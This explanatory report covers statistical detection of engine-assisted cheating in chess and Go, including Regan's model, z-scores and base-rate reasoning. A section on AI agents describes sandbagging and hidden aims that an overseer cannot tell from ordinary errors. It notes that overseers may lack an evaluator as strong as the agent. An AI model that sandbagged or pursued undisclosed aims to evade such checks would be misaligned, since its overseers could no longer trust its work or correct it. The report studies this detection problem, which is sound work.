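# Detecting hidden superhuman optimization from behaviour: chess, Go and AI agents

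## The problem of recognising help from a stronger mind

Computer programs called engines now play chess and Go far better than any human, and an ordinary phone can run a strong one. Players openly use engines to study their finished games, but using one during a game is cheating. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) distinguishes analysis from cheating by whether the game has ended.

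Often nobody sees a player cheat, so a tournament official or the staff of a playing site must judge from the game record whether the player found the moves alone. The record lists the moves and sometimes the time the player took over each one. Judging is difficult because the suspected helper plays better than the people reviewing the game and any human expert they could consult.

People who oversee AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction) may face a similar problem. An agent may be better at its work than the people checking it, who would have a record of its actions and might want to know whether it was pursuing an undisclosed goal. Chess and Go are useful for studying this problem because the actions are few and fully recorded, and officials have had to rule on real cases.

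Expert intuition about single moves is of limited use in judging whether a player had help. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to predict human moves, and the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. An article in The Conversation on cheating at chess uses this case to argue that such a move by a person would be evidence that the idea came from elsewhere, but not proof, because any human could make it. Over enough games, somebody will play moves without help that looked very unlikely beforehand.

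Investigators examine many moves together, using an engine that plays better than they do. They run this reference engine on the game and compare the player's moves with its choices and scores.

### What an engine computes

Stockfish is a free chess engine that regularly wins the engine championships. From the current position, it tries possible moves, the opponent's replies, and its own replies to those, then scores the position at the end of each line by how good it is for White. It then works backwards, assuming that each side plays its best move, so it takes the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move. It repeats the whole search one half-move deeper each time until its time runs out.

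Chess has too many moves for an exhaustive search to go far. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and most later positions offer more. The Stockfish developers explain that even at millions of positions per second, a full search would stall at a depth of perhaps eight or ten half-moves. Modern engines get deeper by dropping lines that look poor, searching doubtful ones only briefly, and following important ones, such as checks, further than the rest. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers about one and a half moves at each turn, out of the 20 to 40 available. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain search would have found.

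An engine's ranking of moves is an estimate, though a far better one than any human could make. In theory, every chess position is won, drawn or lost, and a good move is any move that does not worsen that result. For many positions, even the best engines cannot tell which it is. A newer version or a longer search may rank a different move first, so the claim that a player "chose the engine's move" means little unless we know which engine it was and how long it ran. Asking an engine to score several candidate moves also weakens the best move it finds, because it spends computation on the alternatives.

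Chess engines give their scores in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). A score of +1.50 originally meant an advantage worth a pawn and a half. The Stockfish developers now set the scale so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning, while 0.00 means an almost certain draw. They derived those chances from games that Stockfish played against itself, so the chances may not hold for two club players who reach the same position.

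Centipawn loss is the gap between the engine's scores for its best move and for the move the player chose. If the best move keeps an advantage of +0.60 and the player's move leaves +0.25, the loss is 35 centipawns. The average loss over many moves roughly measures quality of play, with lower averages meaning stronger play. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, counts a loss of 100 centipawns or more as a mistake and one of 200 or more as a blunder that loses the game.

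In Go engines of the AlphaGo type, a neural network trained on a very large number of games proposes promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores variations, returning most often to the moves that keep looking good. The main output is a win rate, the estimated probability that a given side wins. Later engines such as KataGo add an expected score margin, the number of points by which that side should finish ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compare this margin to the centipawn but consider it the better unit, because points decide a game of Go and pawns do not decide a game of chess.

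A mistake that loses one point might lower the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end, when little time remains to win the point back. The margin is easier to interpret for judging how well someone played, because a one-point error is the same size at every stage of the game and strong Go players already think in points.

### How large the gap is

Players' strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Ratings come from results. Their purpose is to predict a player's expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

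expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. *Some comments on the Rating system*, published by FIDE, the international chess federation, presents this formula as a close approximation to the printed tables FIDE uses in practice. FIDE (2023) describes the scale as arbitrary. It has no natural zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players whose results connect them.

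The best human chess players are rated about 2800. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. In May 2024, Regan gave ratings of around 3530 to 3545 for the leading engines, with Stockfish 16 at 3544. If the human and engine ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games against Stockfish 16, or about three draws and no wins.

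Human and engine ratings are not quite on the same scale. Engines get their ratings by playing other engines, and the rating depends on the list. Schüle (2026), in the engine rating list *CEGT*, put Stockfish 18 at 3612. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, put the same version at 3875 on a list where engines get more thinking time and start from openings chosen to avoid draws. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, so that nobody mistakes it for a human rating. To place an engine properly on the human scale, a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins, which the Stockfish developers now consider almost impossible.

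Comparing thinking time avoids the problem of scales. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated, without a match to test it, that version 11 on an ordinary four-core processor could play level with the human world champion while using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Every major release since then has been stronger. The newest, Stockfish 19, gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor in the developers' tests.

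The figure of "about 3500" is a convention, but the detection problem doesn't depend on the exact number. The gap between engines and humans is so large that no human can confirm the quality of the suspect moves unaided. However, a player who copies one engine move after another will soon be playing at a level that no human has reached, which an investigator can measure.

### From odd moves to a measured excess

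The simplest measurement is the move-match rate, the share of a player's moves that match the reference engine's first choice, or one of its first few. Regan finds that in 8 to 10% of positions several moves tie for best, so the investigator has to decide whether playing any of them counts as a match. Regan also removes common opening moves, which players know by heart.

A high match rate with an engine is not enough to show that a player had help, because some games are full of forced replies that any competent player would find, and strong players agree with engines more often than weak ones do. The investigator needs to know how many matches to expect from an honest player of the same strength, and how much that number varies by chance. Chess.com, the largest chess website, keeps the details of its system secret. The Conversation reports that, according to the company, the core of the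 system is a statistical model of how likely a human is to match an engine's top choices. Regan's model, which calculates the expected matches position by position, is the best documented of the published methods in this report's chess sources.

The z-score expresses how far a result lies from such an expectation. It is the observed figure minus the expected one, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results usually vary by chance. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 60 heads is a z-score of 2 and 70 heads is a z-score of 4. About one person in 35 would get 60 heads or more, but only about one in 25,000 would get 70 or more. Regan reports first-stage screening results on this scale, with 50 as the expectation for a player of the given rating and 5 as the standard deviation.

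A false positive is an honest player the test flags. If 500 people each flip a fair coin 100 times, an official who accuses everyone with 60 or more heads will accuse about 14 innocent people.

The base rate is the share of cheaters in a group before considering evidence about any particular person. Suppose one flipper in 5,000 uses a loaded coin, which is roughly the rate of cheating Regan believes occurs in in-person chess. Among 5,000 flippers, about 140 honest ones will get at least 60 heads in 100 flips, alongside at most one cheat. Nearly everyone who scores that high is therefore honest, even though such a score is unusual for an honest person.

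### Hidden skill, withheld skill and hidden aims

An AI agent works for an overseer, the person or institution responsible for checking its behaviour. The overseer has a complete record of the agent's actions and knows its assigned task, but could not have chosen such good actions and cannot always tell why they are good. Could the overseer tell from this record that the agent is steering toward an outcome it has not disclosed?

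This differs from the chess question, where a cheat is openly trying to win, like any other player, but conceals where the skill comes from. "Something is hidden" can mean at least three things, and a test for one may be useless for the others.

Hidden skill is ability beyond what the player or agent has declared. A club player who secretly relays an engine's moves shows it, as would an AI system whose work was much better than its developers believed possible. Match rates and centipawn loss are well suited to detecting it, because they can show when someone performs above the ceiling that their declared ability implies.

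An agent can also hide its skill by deliberately performing below its real ability on a test, which AI researchers usually call sandbagging. A search for excessive quality won't detect this, but the kinds of errors the agent makes may still reveal it. Regan recounts a 2012 test in which the former world champion Garry Kasparov distinguished five games by human masters rated around 2200 from five games by engines weakened to that level. Ten games is a small sample, though, and an agent that chose its errors carefully might be much harder to detect than a weakened engine.

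An agent with a hidden aim may be exactly as able as everyone believes but use that ability for something else. Go offers an innocent example of how hard it can be to infer an aim from moves. AlphaGo was famous for "slack" moves, which gave up points for no visible reason in games it was already winning. Observers first took them for mistakes. As Egri-Nagy and Törmänen explain, the program selected moves for the probability of winning, regardless of margin, so its choice of moves did not depend on efficiency once the win was secure. The slack moves lost points but did not lower its chance of winning.

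Nobody hid AlphaGo's objective, but experts still misread its moves when they judged them by the wrong objective. An overseer who knows only a system's declared aim has a harder task. Actions that serve a second aim may cause small losses on the declared aim that look like ordinary errors. If those actions serve the declared aim as well as the alternatives would, the overseer has no loss to detect.

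Chess tests for hidden skill score moves against an aim that everyone knows, using an engine about as strong as the suspected helper. An overseer of a more capable AI agent may have neither a known aim to score its actions against nor an evaluator about as strong as the agent.

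## How chess statistics model human error

A player's move-match rate depends on the positions as well as on the player. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at the 1979 Montreal grandmaster tournament, each with 12 points out of 18. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, reports that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the field, while Karpov matched it on 49.9%, the lowest by more than two percentage points. About half of that gap came from the kind of game each man played, since Regan's model predicted a rate of 56.8% in Tal's positions and 51.0% in Karpov's.

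Regan therefore rejects fixed cutoffs, such as punishing anyone who matches the engine on 70% of moves. One grandmaster matched on 69.1% at a 2012 tournament but scored only 3½ points out of 9.

Forced moves account for part of every player's match rate with a chess engine. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, written for tournament officials in 2025, Regan supposes that about a fifth of positions have a forced or otherwise obvious best move. He expects a player rated 1400 to match Stockfish 16 on 39% of moves, a player rated 2100 on about 50%, and a player rated 2800 on 61%. A gap of 1,400 rating points therefore adds only 22 matches per hundred moves. On the less obvious four-fifths of positions, the expected rate is almost 25% for the 1400 player and just over 50% for the 2800 player, so even the best humans would disagree with the engine on about half of the moves that need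 thought.

Those figures are also specific to one engine and its search limits. Regan's 2013 table, based on older engine analysis, has 47.3% for a rating of 2100 and 57.8% for 2800.

An engine's first choice can change during a search. An aggrieved opponent watching the analysis may count a match if the suspect's move comes top at any moment, which inflates the match rate. Regan fixes the procedure in advance. He runs the engine long enough for its choice to settle, but not much longer than a cheat could plausibly have run it. By default he counts turns 9 to 60 of every game, so that nobody can pick out a stretch that happens to match well.

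### Suspicious games from before the engines

Games played before chess engines existed can test any measure of similarity to an engine. If a game from 1889 looks like cheating, the result is a false positive. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) searched for such games on a large scale in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*.

*Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), a chess blogger's review of their paper, describes how the two researchers analysed 70,000 games from the years up to 1950 and 50,000 from 1950 to 2005. They first used Stockfish 3 to search every game to a depth of 8 half-moves. They then searched the 25,000 most suspicious games again to depth 10, and kept narrowing the set until 250 remained, which they searched to depth 22. They also built a tree of 87 million opening positions from a database of 7 million games, so that they could leave out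 moves that earlier players had already made.

They used two measures, both defined in *A UCI-based Chess Game Analyser*, the University of Kent home page for their software. The coincidence value is the share of a player's moves, after the known opening, that the engine scores as equal to its own first choice. The average error is the mean centipawn loss over all the player's moves after that opening. Counting equal scores as matches is fairer than requiring the engine's exact move, because a king can often reach the same square by two routes.

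In 1857 Paul Morphy followed known moves for about 14 turns and then played 10 new ones that all matched Stockfish's. In New York in 1889, Max Weiss left known moves after about six turns, then played 26 perfect moves in a row and won. *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, says that Regan's system would have flagged at least 92 players in the corpus. However, the researchers' own software reports the two simpler measures, so the number is better evidence against raw similarity scores than against Regan's model.

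If each of the 92 represents one game, the rate is below one in a thousand. At that rate, ten million honest games would still produce more than 7,000 suspicious performances, and large playing sites have to deal with numbers on that scale.

The probability of Weiss's run of 26 matches depends on how hard each move was to find, so the run can't be interpreted without an estimate of that difficulty. If he had a 60% chance of matching on each move, a run that long would happen about once in 590,000 attempts. If his positions were easy enough to raise that chance to 80%, it would happen about once in 330.

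Barnes and Hernandez-Castro conclude that it is generally unsafe to treat the moves of a single game as even preliminary evidence of cheating. They also found that no game has a definitive similarity score, because the score changes with search depth and, if the engine runs on several processor threads, between identical runs.

### From engine scores to probabilities

Regan's model estimates the chance that an honest player of a given strength would choose each move in each position. It uses the engine's scores and a few numbers that describe the player, but no information about pieces or board geometry.

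The engine first scores the legal moves. The model then calculates each move's shortfall, d, which is how much worse the move is than the best one. *Article on Fair Play*, a guide to the system from the British chess league 4NCL, explains that Regan scales these shortfalls to count for less when one side is already far ahead. People take less care over half a pawn when they are winning by a rook. Regan compares them to shoppers who notice a ten-kronor difference in the price of a pub lunch but not in the price of a car.

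Next, the model divides the shortfall by the player's sensitivity, s, and raises the result to the power of the player's consistency, c. If p₁ is the probability of the engine's first choice and pᵢ that of another move, then

log(1/pᵢ) / log(1/p₁) = exp((dᵢ/s)^c)

The probabilities of all the moves must sum to one, which determines p₁ and therefore the rest. Equivalently, pᵢ = p₁^r, where r is the right-hand side of the equation. A move as good as the best has d = 0 and r = 1, so it gets the same probability. As the shortfall grows, r grows and the probability falls.

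If a position has two legal moves and the second is worse than the first by exactly s, then d/s is 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, r is e, or about 2.718. Solving p₁ + p₁^2.718 = 1 gives p₁ ≈ 0.667, which leaves about 0.333 for the worse move. Sensitivity is therefore the size of error at which a player with only two options picks the worse one about a third of the time, whatever the value of c.

A lower s means that the player notices smaller differences, which Regan associates with strategic skill like Karpov's. A higher c makes large errors rarer, which Regan associates with Tal, who survived wild tactical positions. Regan fitted both men's play at Montreal with Stockfish 11 and got s = 0.0156 pawns and c = 0.307 for Karpov, and s = 0.0262 and c = 0.365 for Tal. In the basic equation for a two-move position, if the second move is a tenth of a pawn worse, the chance that the player chooses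 it is 22% with Karpov's values and 24% with Tal's. If it is a whole pawn worse, the chance is 7.1% with Karpov's values and 6.2% with Tal's.

Economists and machine-learning researchers normally use a simpler form without the double logarithm, in which each probability is p₁ multiplied by a factor that depends only on the shortfall. In Regan's form, each probability is a power of p₁, so its ratio to p₁ also depends on the competing moves. If the exponent r is 2, the second move is half as likely as the first when p₁ is 0.5, but only three-tenths as likely when many alternatives reduce p₁ to 0.3. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) justifies the added complexity on practical grounds, because the simpler model works in many fields but not in chess. When Regan fitted the simpler model to real games, it grossly underestimated how often people play the engine's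 second and third choices, whereas the double-log version underestimates this only slightly.

Its drawback is instability, which showed up when Regan tried to add a third feature of human choice, people's tendency to fall for moves that look good in a shallow search but bad in a deeper one. He first gave this tendency its own parameter, but the fitted values were far too large and made the model unstable. He replaced it with a narrower parameter, ev (for "eagerness"), which mainly governs choices between moves of equal final value. Scores from shallower searches still affect the shortfalls. In about 15% of positions, the model now predicts that a player will prefer some inferior move to the engine's first choice, and this raised the share of moves it predicts correctly by two or three percentage points.

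### Fitting the model to ratings

Regan connects s and c with playing strength using games between people of known rating. His training data are in-person games played at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019. He groups them by rating at 25-point intervals, from 1025 to 2825, and generally uses games in which both players are within 10 points of the group's rating.

For each group, the software adjusts s and c until the model's projected number of first-choice matches and projected scaled centipawn loss equal the players' actual totals. When it also fits ev, it matches a third total, the number of moves that tie for best. Regan chose this approach because maximum likelihood, the textbook method of picking the parameters that make the observed moves most probable, does poorly on chess data.

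The resulting table lists the parameters s and c for each rating. To estimate a player's intrinsic performance rating, one fits s and c to their games and finds the matching rating in the table. At Montreal, Karpov had an official rating of 2705 and an intrinsic rating of 2625 ± 155, while Tal had an official rating of 2615 and an intrinsic rating of 2730 ± 185. Eighteen games each were not enough to show which of them had played better, let alone to detect a modest amount of help. For the whole tournament, the intrinsic rating was 2575 ± 50, a little below the players' average rating of 2621.

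The margin of error in a rating estimated from moves shrinks slowly as positions are added. *CSE702 Week 6A*, notes from Regan's graduate seminar at the University at Buffalo, gives the program's output for an entire open tournament in Cambridge in February 2024. The filters removed openings, repeated positions, one-sided positions and positions with a single legal move, leaving 28,176 of 34,418 turns. From these the program calculated an intrinsic rating of 2191, plus or minus about 26 points. One player in one event provides perhaps a hundredth of that data, so the margin for a single player is much wider.

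### Testing for an excess

An intrinsic rating is easy to grasp, but for a formal test Regan starts from the player's official rating. He takes the s and c that go with it, projects the probability of a match in every position, and asks whether the player made too many. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write out the statistic:

z = (actual matches − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

For each position, the model gives a probability p that the player chooses the engine's first choice. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches with the engine. Each position behaves like the toss of a loaded coin with variance p(1 − p), and the sum of these variances is the variance of the number of matches.

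Suppose a player faces 200 positions with p = 0.5 in each. The expected number of matches is 100, and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. A player who makes 120 matches has a z-score of 20/7.07 = 2.83.

If instead half of the positions are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, the expectation is still 100, but the standard deviation falls to 4.24 because each move is more predictable. The same 120 matches would then give z = 4.71. Two players with the same match rate and expectation can therefore have very different z-scores.

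Regan runs two companion tests alongside this one. The first compares the player's scaled average error with the projected error. This distinguishes a near miss from a blunder, which a match count treats alike as non-matches. The second counts any move that ties for best, so the result doesn't depend on which of several equal moves the engine happens to list first. Many accusers prefer to count matches with any of the engine's top three moves. Regan has such a measure but keeps it out of the main test because, according to the University at Buffalo notes, its z-scores are almost always positive in the fit they discuss, so it tends to produce false alarms.

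The formula wrongly assumes that each decision is independent. A player who finds a good three-move plan may match the engine three times because of one idea. *London Calling* (2018), a blog post on the model, argues that the dependence is mild, because it mostly links neighbouring moves and players often have to revise their plans at the next turn. The dependence still makes the true spread wider than the formula implies.

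Regan corrects for this by experiment. He repeatedly draws random sets of games from the training data, measures how widely the z-scores of these honest sets vary, and enlarges the standard deviation to match, by an amount that depends on rating. In the Cambridge output, the correction shrinks a top-three z-score from 2.58 to 2.12 and an equal-best z-score from −0.63 to −0.51, a little under a fifth in each case. If the same ratio applied to the 120 matches out of 200, the z-score would fall from 2.83 to about 2.3.

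### How many moves a small advantage needs

Blatant copying shows up quickly, but detecting a small, steady advantage takes a very long record. If a player's honest match rate is 50% and help raises it to 55%, the expected excess after n moves is 0.05n and the standard deviation is 0.5√n, so the expected z-score is 0.1√n. It takes 2,500 moves for this to reach 5, a level at which Regan would consider acting on statistics alone.

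Regan's typical nine-game tournament yields about 200 usable moves, or 22 per game. At that rate the calculation gives:

| Rise in match rate from 50% | Moves for an expected z of 5 | Games |
|---|---|---|
| to 55% | 2,500 | about 112 |
| to 60% | 625 | about 28 |
| to 70% | 156 | about 7 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many moves. These figures are averages, so after 2,500 moves about half of the players with a true rate of 55% would still score below 5 by chance. Adjusting for dependence between moves, using the ratio in the Cambridge output, would raise the 2,500 to about 3,700. The average-error test may need fewer moves because it also measures the size of the mistakes the player avoided.

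A five-percentage-point rise in match rate is worth about 320 rating points, because Regan's expected rates rise by 22 percentage points over 1,400 points of rating. The player rated 2100 would therefore choose moves like someone rated above 2400, but the match test would still need more than a hundred games to reach z = 5.

Such long records also magnify any error in the honest baseline, because its effect grows in direct proportion to the number of moves, while random variation grows only with the square root. Suppose a player's official rating is 64 points too low, which makes the projected match rate about one percentage point too low. Over 200 moves, this adds two unexplained matches and raises the z-score by about 0.3. Over 2,500 moves, it adds 25 matches and raises the z-score by 1, and over 10,000 moves it raises the z-score by 2. Regan raises this problem for people who play more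 than 300 games in weekly online events over half a year. He has validated the test on samples of 4, 9 and 16 games, far fewer than the 112 in the table. The formula's figure of 2,500 moves therefore depends on an exactly correct rating, which no player has.

Young players are the clearest case of outdated ratings, because they often improve faster than their ratings rise. Official ratings stood still for months during the pandemic while children kept learning, so Regan devised his own adjustment. The later version adds about 25 rating points a month for players under 12, 20 for 12- and 13-year-olds, and 15 for older teenagers, with smaller increases for players rated above 2000. In large open tournaments, he often adjusts the ratings of more than half the entrants.

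Faster games need another correction, since people play worse with less time and the main training data come from slow games. Regan uses results from the World Rapid and Blitz Championships to estimate how far, in rating points, playing strength drops in faster games, and assumes that the drop is about the same at every level of skill. Both adjustments are reasonable, but each adds an estimate to the baseline that every later calculation depends on.

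### Quick screening and the full test

The full analysis takes hours of computing per game, too long to run on everyone in a large tournament. FIDE's rules include two stages, screening and a full test, but don't require Regan's formulas for either.

Screening counts how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice and measures scaled centipawn loss. It compares both with broad averages for players of the same rating and combines them into the Raw Outlier Index, which has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Regan labels a score of 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red. With quick access to a server, officials could have scores for a whole tournament within an hour of the last game, but Regan wrote in 2025 that FIDE had not yet committed to maintaining a server for all its arbiters.

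The screening stage does not account for how difficult the player's games were. In 2023, Regan's routine screening of published games gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won 4 points out of 9. He chose the coin-toss scale partly to remind officials that these scores are raw and that only the full test is suitable for reaching a judgment.

The full test replaces the broad averages with the model's projections for the exact positions the player faced. According to Regan, it most often shows that those positions were more forcing or clear-cut than usual. This raises the expected number of matches and lowers the z-score, often into the ordinary range even when screening gave a value above 65.

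In a made-up example, a player rated 2100 makes 65 matches in 100 moves. The expected number from screening is 50, so the result is three standard deviations too high. In the full test, 40 of the positions have an easy best move, with a match probability of 0.85, and the other 60 are harder than average, with a match probability of 0.40. The expected number of matches is now 34 + 24 = 58, and the standard deviation is 4.4. The excess of 7 gives z = 1.6 before any correction for dependence, which is unremarkable.

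The same step can raise a suspect's z-score if the positions were especially difficult, because the full test then predicts fewer matches than the average. Screening could therefore miss a cheat who got help in very difficult games, since a match rate that is ordinary overall may be unusually high for those positions.

### What the validation covers

Regan judges the test by its safety and sensitivity. The test is safe if honest players' z-scores follow the bell curve, at least on its upper side, so that a score of 3 or 4 is as rare as it should be. It is sensitive if real cheats get high scores.

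The evidence on the model's safety is extensive, although much of it comes from Regan, who built the model. The University at Buffalo notes describe two kinds of trial. The first creates "Frankenstein players" by pooling random games from different people, then checks that their scores are as expected. Regan concedes that these pooled games may be more independent of each other than one real person's games, so he also looks at the scores of actual entrants in many large tournaments.

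Although the model has few parameters and contains no knowledge of chess, it also closely predicts frequencies it was not fitted to match. In the Cambridge tournament, it predicted that players would choose the engine's second-ranked move 17.7% of the time, and they did so 18.0% of the time. The predicted and actual figures were 9.1% and 9.2% for the third-ranked move, and both were 5.8% for the fourth. The model predicted errors of at least two pawns on 1.97% of the relevant turns, and players made them on 1.99%.

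The model is less accurate at predicting the kind of move people choose. It projected that 22.0% of moves would be captures, but the real share was 27.6%, a difference of 35 standard deviations. It also projected too few knight moves and too many retreats. It is unclear from the notes whether these differences reflect human habits or a fault in the projections. Captures made up 26.5% of the engine's own first choices, close to the human figure, so a distinctly human preference for capturing cannot fully explain the gap. The errors do not directly enter the three main tests, but they show that a model can predict totals well while predicting particular types of move poorly.

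There is much less evidence about the test's sensitivity. Before the pandemic, there were few undisputed cheats to test the system on beyond individual anecdotes, and according to the notes this is still true of in-person chess. Honest games are plentiful because almost everyone in pre-smartphone archives played without help. To measure how many cheats the test misses, researchers need players whose cheating was established by a confession or physical evidence, and they need to know which moves had help. They can't use cases found because of a high z-score, since those exclude everyone the test missed.

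Critics have long argued that a player who consults an engine on a few critical moves per game will score within the range of chance. Regan accepts in *Littlewood's Law* (2013), a blog post on rare events, that his test can take such a case no further if the score is not significant. Oxera makes the same point about strong grandmasters, who may need help only once or twice in a game. They could also play the engine's second or third choice to lower their match rate.

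Regan's 2025 account keeps the two-stage structure and cites his 2011 to 2015 papers for the technical details. In the newest proposal, Turk and Polson recommend keeping his move-by-move probabilities and adding a measure of when the good moves occur, because the total number of moves that match the engine's is the same however they are arranged within a game. They tested the idea on simulated players, and FIDE has not adopted it.

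### What the playing sites disclose

Chess.com keeps most of its system secret, citing legal and practical reasons. University of Oxford's *chess how to spot a potential cheat* quotes a statement in which the company says that, besides modelling engine matches, it compares suspects' play with the confirmed honest play of some of the greatest players in history. This comparison doesn't depend on the suspect's rating, so a lagging rating cannot distort it, but it can catch only people who play better than those players did.

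In 2022 Chess.com published a long report about one player that listed several of its methods for detecting cheating. *Chess cheating* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, tidied up the list, which begins with comparing moves to engine recommendations. The post adds that the course of a player's career contains information that a single game lacks.

Secrecy makes the system harder to evade but also harder to assess. According to a blogger who reviewed their paper, Barnes and Hernandez-Castro thought secrecy was a poor long-term defence because a secret method loses its value once somebody works it out.

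Lichess shows users an average centipawn loss when they ask for analysis of a game. The 4NCL guide tentatively suggests that this is close to Regan's average error. Oxera describes a 2021 experiment in which Patria and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,000 Lichess games by cheats and non-cheats, to see whether the networks could detect patterns that engine scores miss. The networks classified new games correctly only 52 to 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. This was partly because the researchers had to label every move by a banned player as engine-assisted.

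Online sites can also record exactly how long a player spends on each move. In 2013, Regan listed move times among the extra information chess servers use, along with telltale signs and the profiles of particular engines. A person who relays moves from a second screen might take as long over an obvious recapture as over a difficult decision, and a match count would not reveal this.

Tests that use thinking time also need a baseline from honest players, whose quick moves can be more accurate than their slow ones. Regan studied the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, and found that the players performed close to their average rating of 2627 overall. On moves they made within five seconds, they played at a level well over 3000, higher than any human's rating. When they thought for at least ten minutes, they played at only about 2200, probably because people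 answer easy positions quickly and get stuck on hard ones. A rule that treated fast, accurate moves as a sign of engine use would therefore flag some of the best players in the world for honest play.

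## From an unusual score to a verdict

An honest player has about a 1 in 31,574 chance of getting a z-score of 4 or more in a given event. The chance that a player with such a score is honest also depends on how common cheating is, so the same score can justify a ban in one setting but only a closer look in another.

### Turning a score into odds

Bayes' rule combines the score with the base rate:

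odds of cheating after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a cheat scores this high / chance that an honest player does)

Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 cheat online. He compares detecting in-person cheating to testing for a rare cancer, and detecting online cheating to testing for Covid.

Suppose that every cheat scores at least 4. The fraction in brackets is then 31,574. In person, the odds before the test are 1 to 4,999, so afterwards they are about 6 to 1, and roughly one flagged player in seven is innocent. Online, with a base rate of 1 in 50, the odds are about 640 to 1, which Regan rounds to 600. The same calculation for other scores gives:

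| z-score, at least | Honest players who reach it | Odds of cheating in person (1 in 5,000) | Odds of cheating online (1 in 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 1 to 31 | 3 to 1 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 1 to 7 | 15 to 1 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 6 to 1 | 640 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 19 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 700 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

These odds are the best case for the accuser, because many cheats will score lower. If the test is safe in Regan's sense, the bell curve fixes the rate at which it flags honest players at 1 in 31,574, however many cheats it misses. Catching only a tenth of cheats would therefore cut the online odds to about 64 to 1, and a player flagged in person would more likely be honest than not. Regan argues that the odds would stay at 600 to 1 because the test would also be only a tenth as likely to flag the one brilliant honest player,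 but that contradicts the fixed rate.

The table also groups together everyone above a threshold, including players with scores of 6 or 7, who are nearly all cheats, so the case against a player who scores exactly 5 is weaker than "5 or more" suggests. If cheats' scores vary around their average as much as honest players' do, a score of exactly z is at most e^(z²/2) times as likely for a cheat as for an honest player. For z = 5 that is about 268,000, which gives odds of at most 54 to 1 that an in-person player with that score cheated.

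### Counting everyone who was tested

With enough players, some honest player will get an extraordinary score. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Regan counts about 100,000 player-events a year, where a player-event is one player in one notable tournament whose games survive. Even if every player were honest, there would be about a 1 in 35 chance that at least one reached z = 5 in a year, and about a 1 in 10 chance that at least one reached 4.75.

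The 1 in 35 is the chance that some honest player scores at least 5 during the year, not the chance that a player who scored that high is innocent. At a base rate of 1 in 5,000, about 20 of the year's 100,000 performances are by cheats. If all 20 score at least 5, compared with an expected 0.03 honest scores that high, the odds that such a score came from a cheat are about 700 to 1, as in the table. Doubling the number of tournaments doubles both the 20 and the 0.03, so the odds stay the same.

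An official who has already allowed for the base rate should therefore not also divide the odds by 100,000, the number of players. Doing so would turn odds of 700 to 1 in favour of cheating into about 140 to 1 against, and almost no score would be enough to convict anyone. The number of players is useful for setting policy, because officials can use it to estimate how often a given threshold will catch an honest player. A threshold of z = 4 would do so about three times a year, and z = 5 about once in 35 years.

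The choice of a year is arbitrary. The chance of seeing an honest score of 5 is tiny over a single weekend, but over 50 years we would expect one or two. Regan's first answer to this 50-year objection borrows from the doomsday argument, which draws conclusions from one's own place in a long series. If an honest 5 turns up about once in 50 years, it would be surprising to see one so early in the model's use.

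He also suggests weighing the false alarms against the rate at which real cases arrive, which he tentatively calls a better argument. This is sounder because a longer window increases both. On this basis he would divide the face-value odds by 25,000 to 50,000 instead of 100,000, and he considers a score of 5 acceptable. That range follows if two to four real cheats a year score 5 or more. The odds are then between 70 and 140 to 1, well below the 700 to 1 that would result if the test caught all 20.

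### How sure is sure enough?

Sports tribunals can choose from three standards of proof. The lowest, the balance of probabilities, requires the panel to find cheating more likely than not. The highest, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is the standard used in criminal trials. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) tends to prefer the intermediate standard, "comfortable satisfaction". CAS has not set a numerical threshold for it, but holds that the confidence required should rise with the gravity of the consequences.

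Regan interprets comfortable satisfaction as a final confidence of 99% to 99.9%, with 99.5% as the best single figure. Decision Desk HQ, an American election-reporting company, uses 99.5% to call election results. Regan's interpretation is demanding for a middle standard, since it leaves very little room above it for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Without other evidence, a z-score of 4 meets the 99.5% threshold in online play, where it gives 99.8% confidence, but not in person, where it gives 86%. The in-person result would still satisfy the balance of probabilities.

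He also suggests working backwards from the number of mistakes people will tolerate. If ten cases a year reach judgment and one wrong verdict in 20 years is acceptable, the target is one error in 200 cases, or 99.5% accuracy. Online chess has more than 10,000 cases a year. If every case only just met the same target, about 50 innocent people a year would lose their cases.

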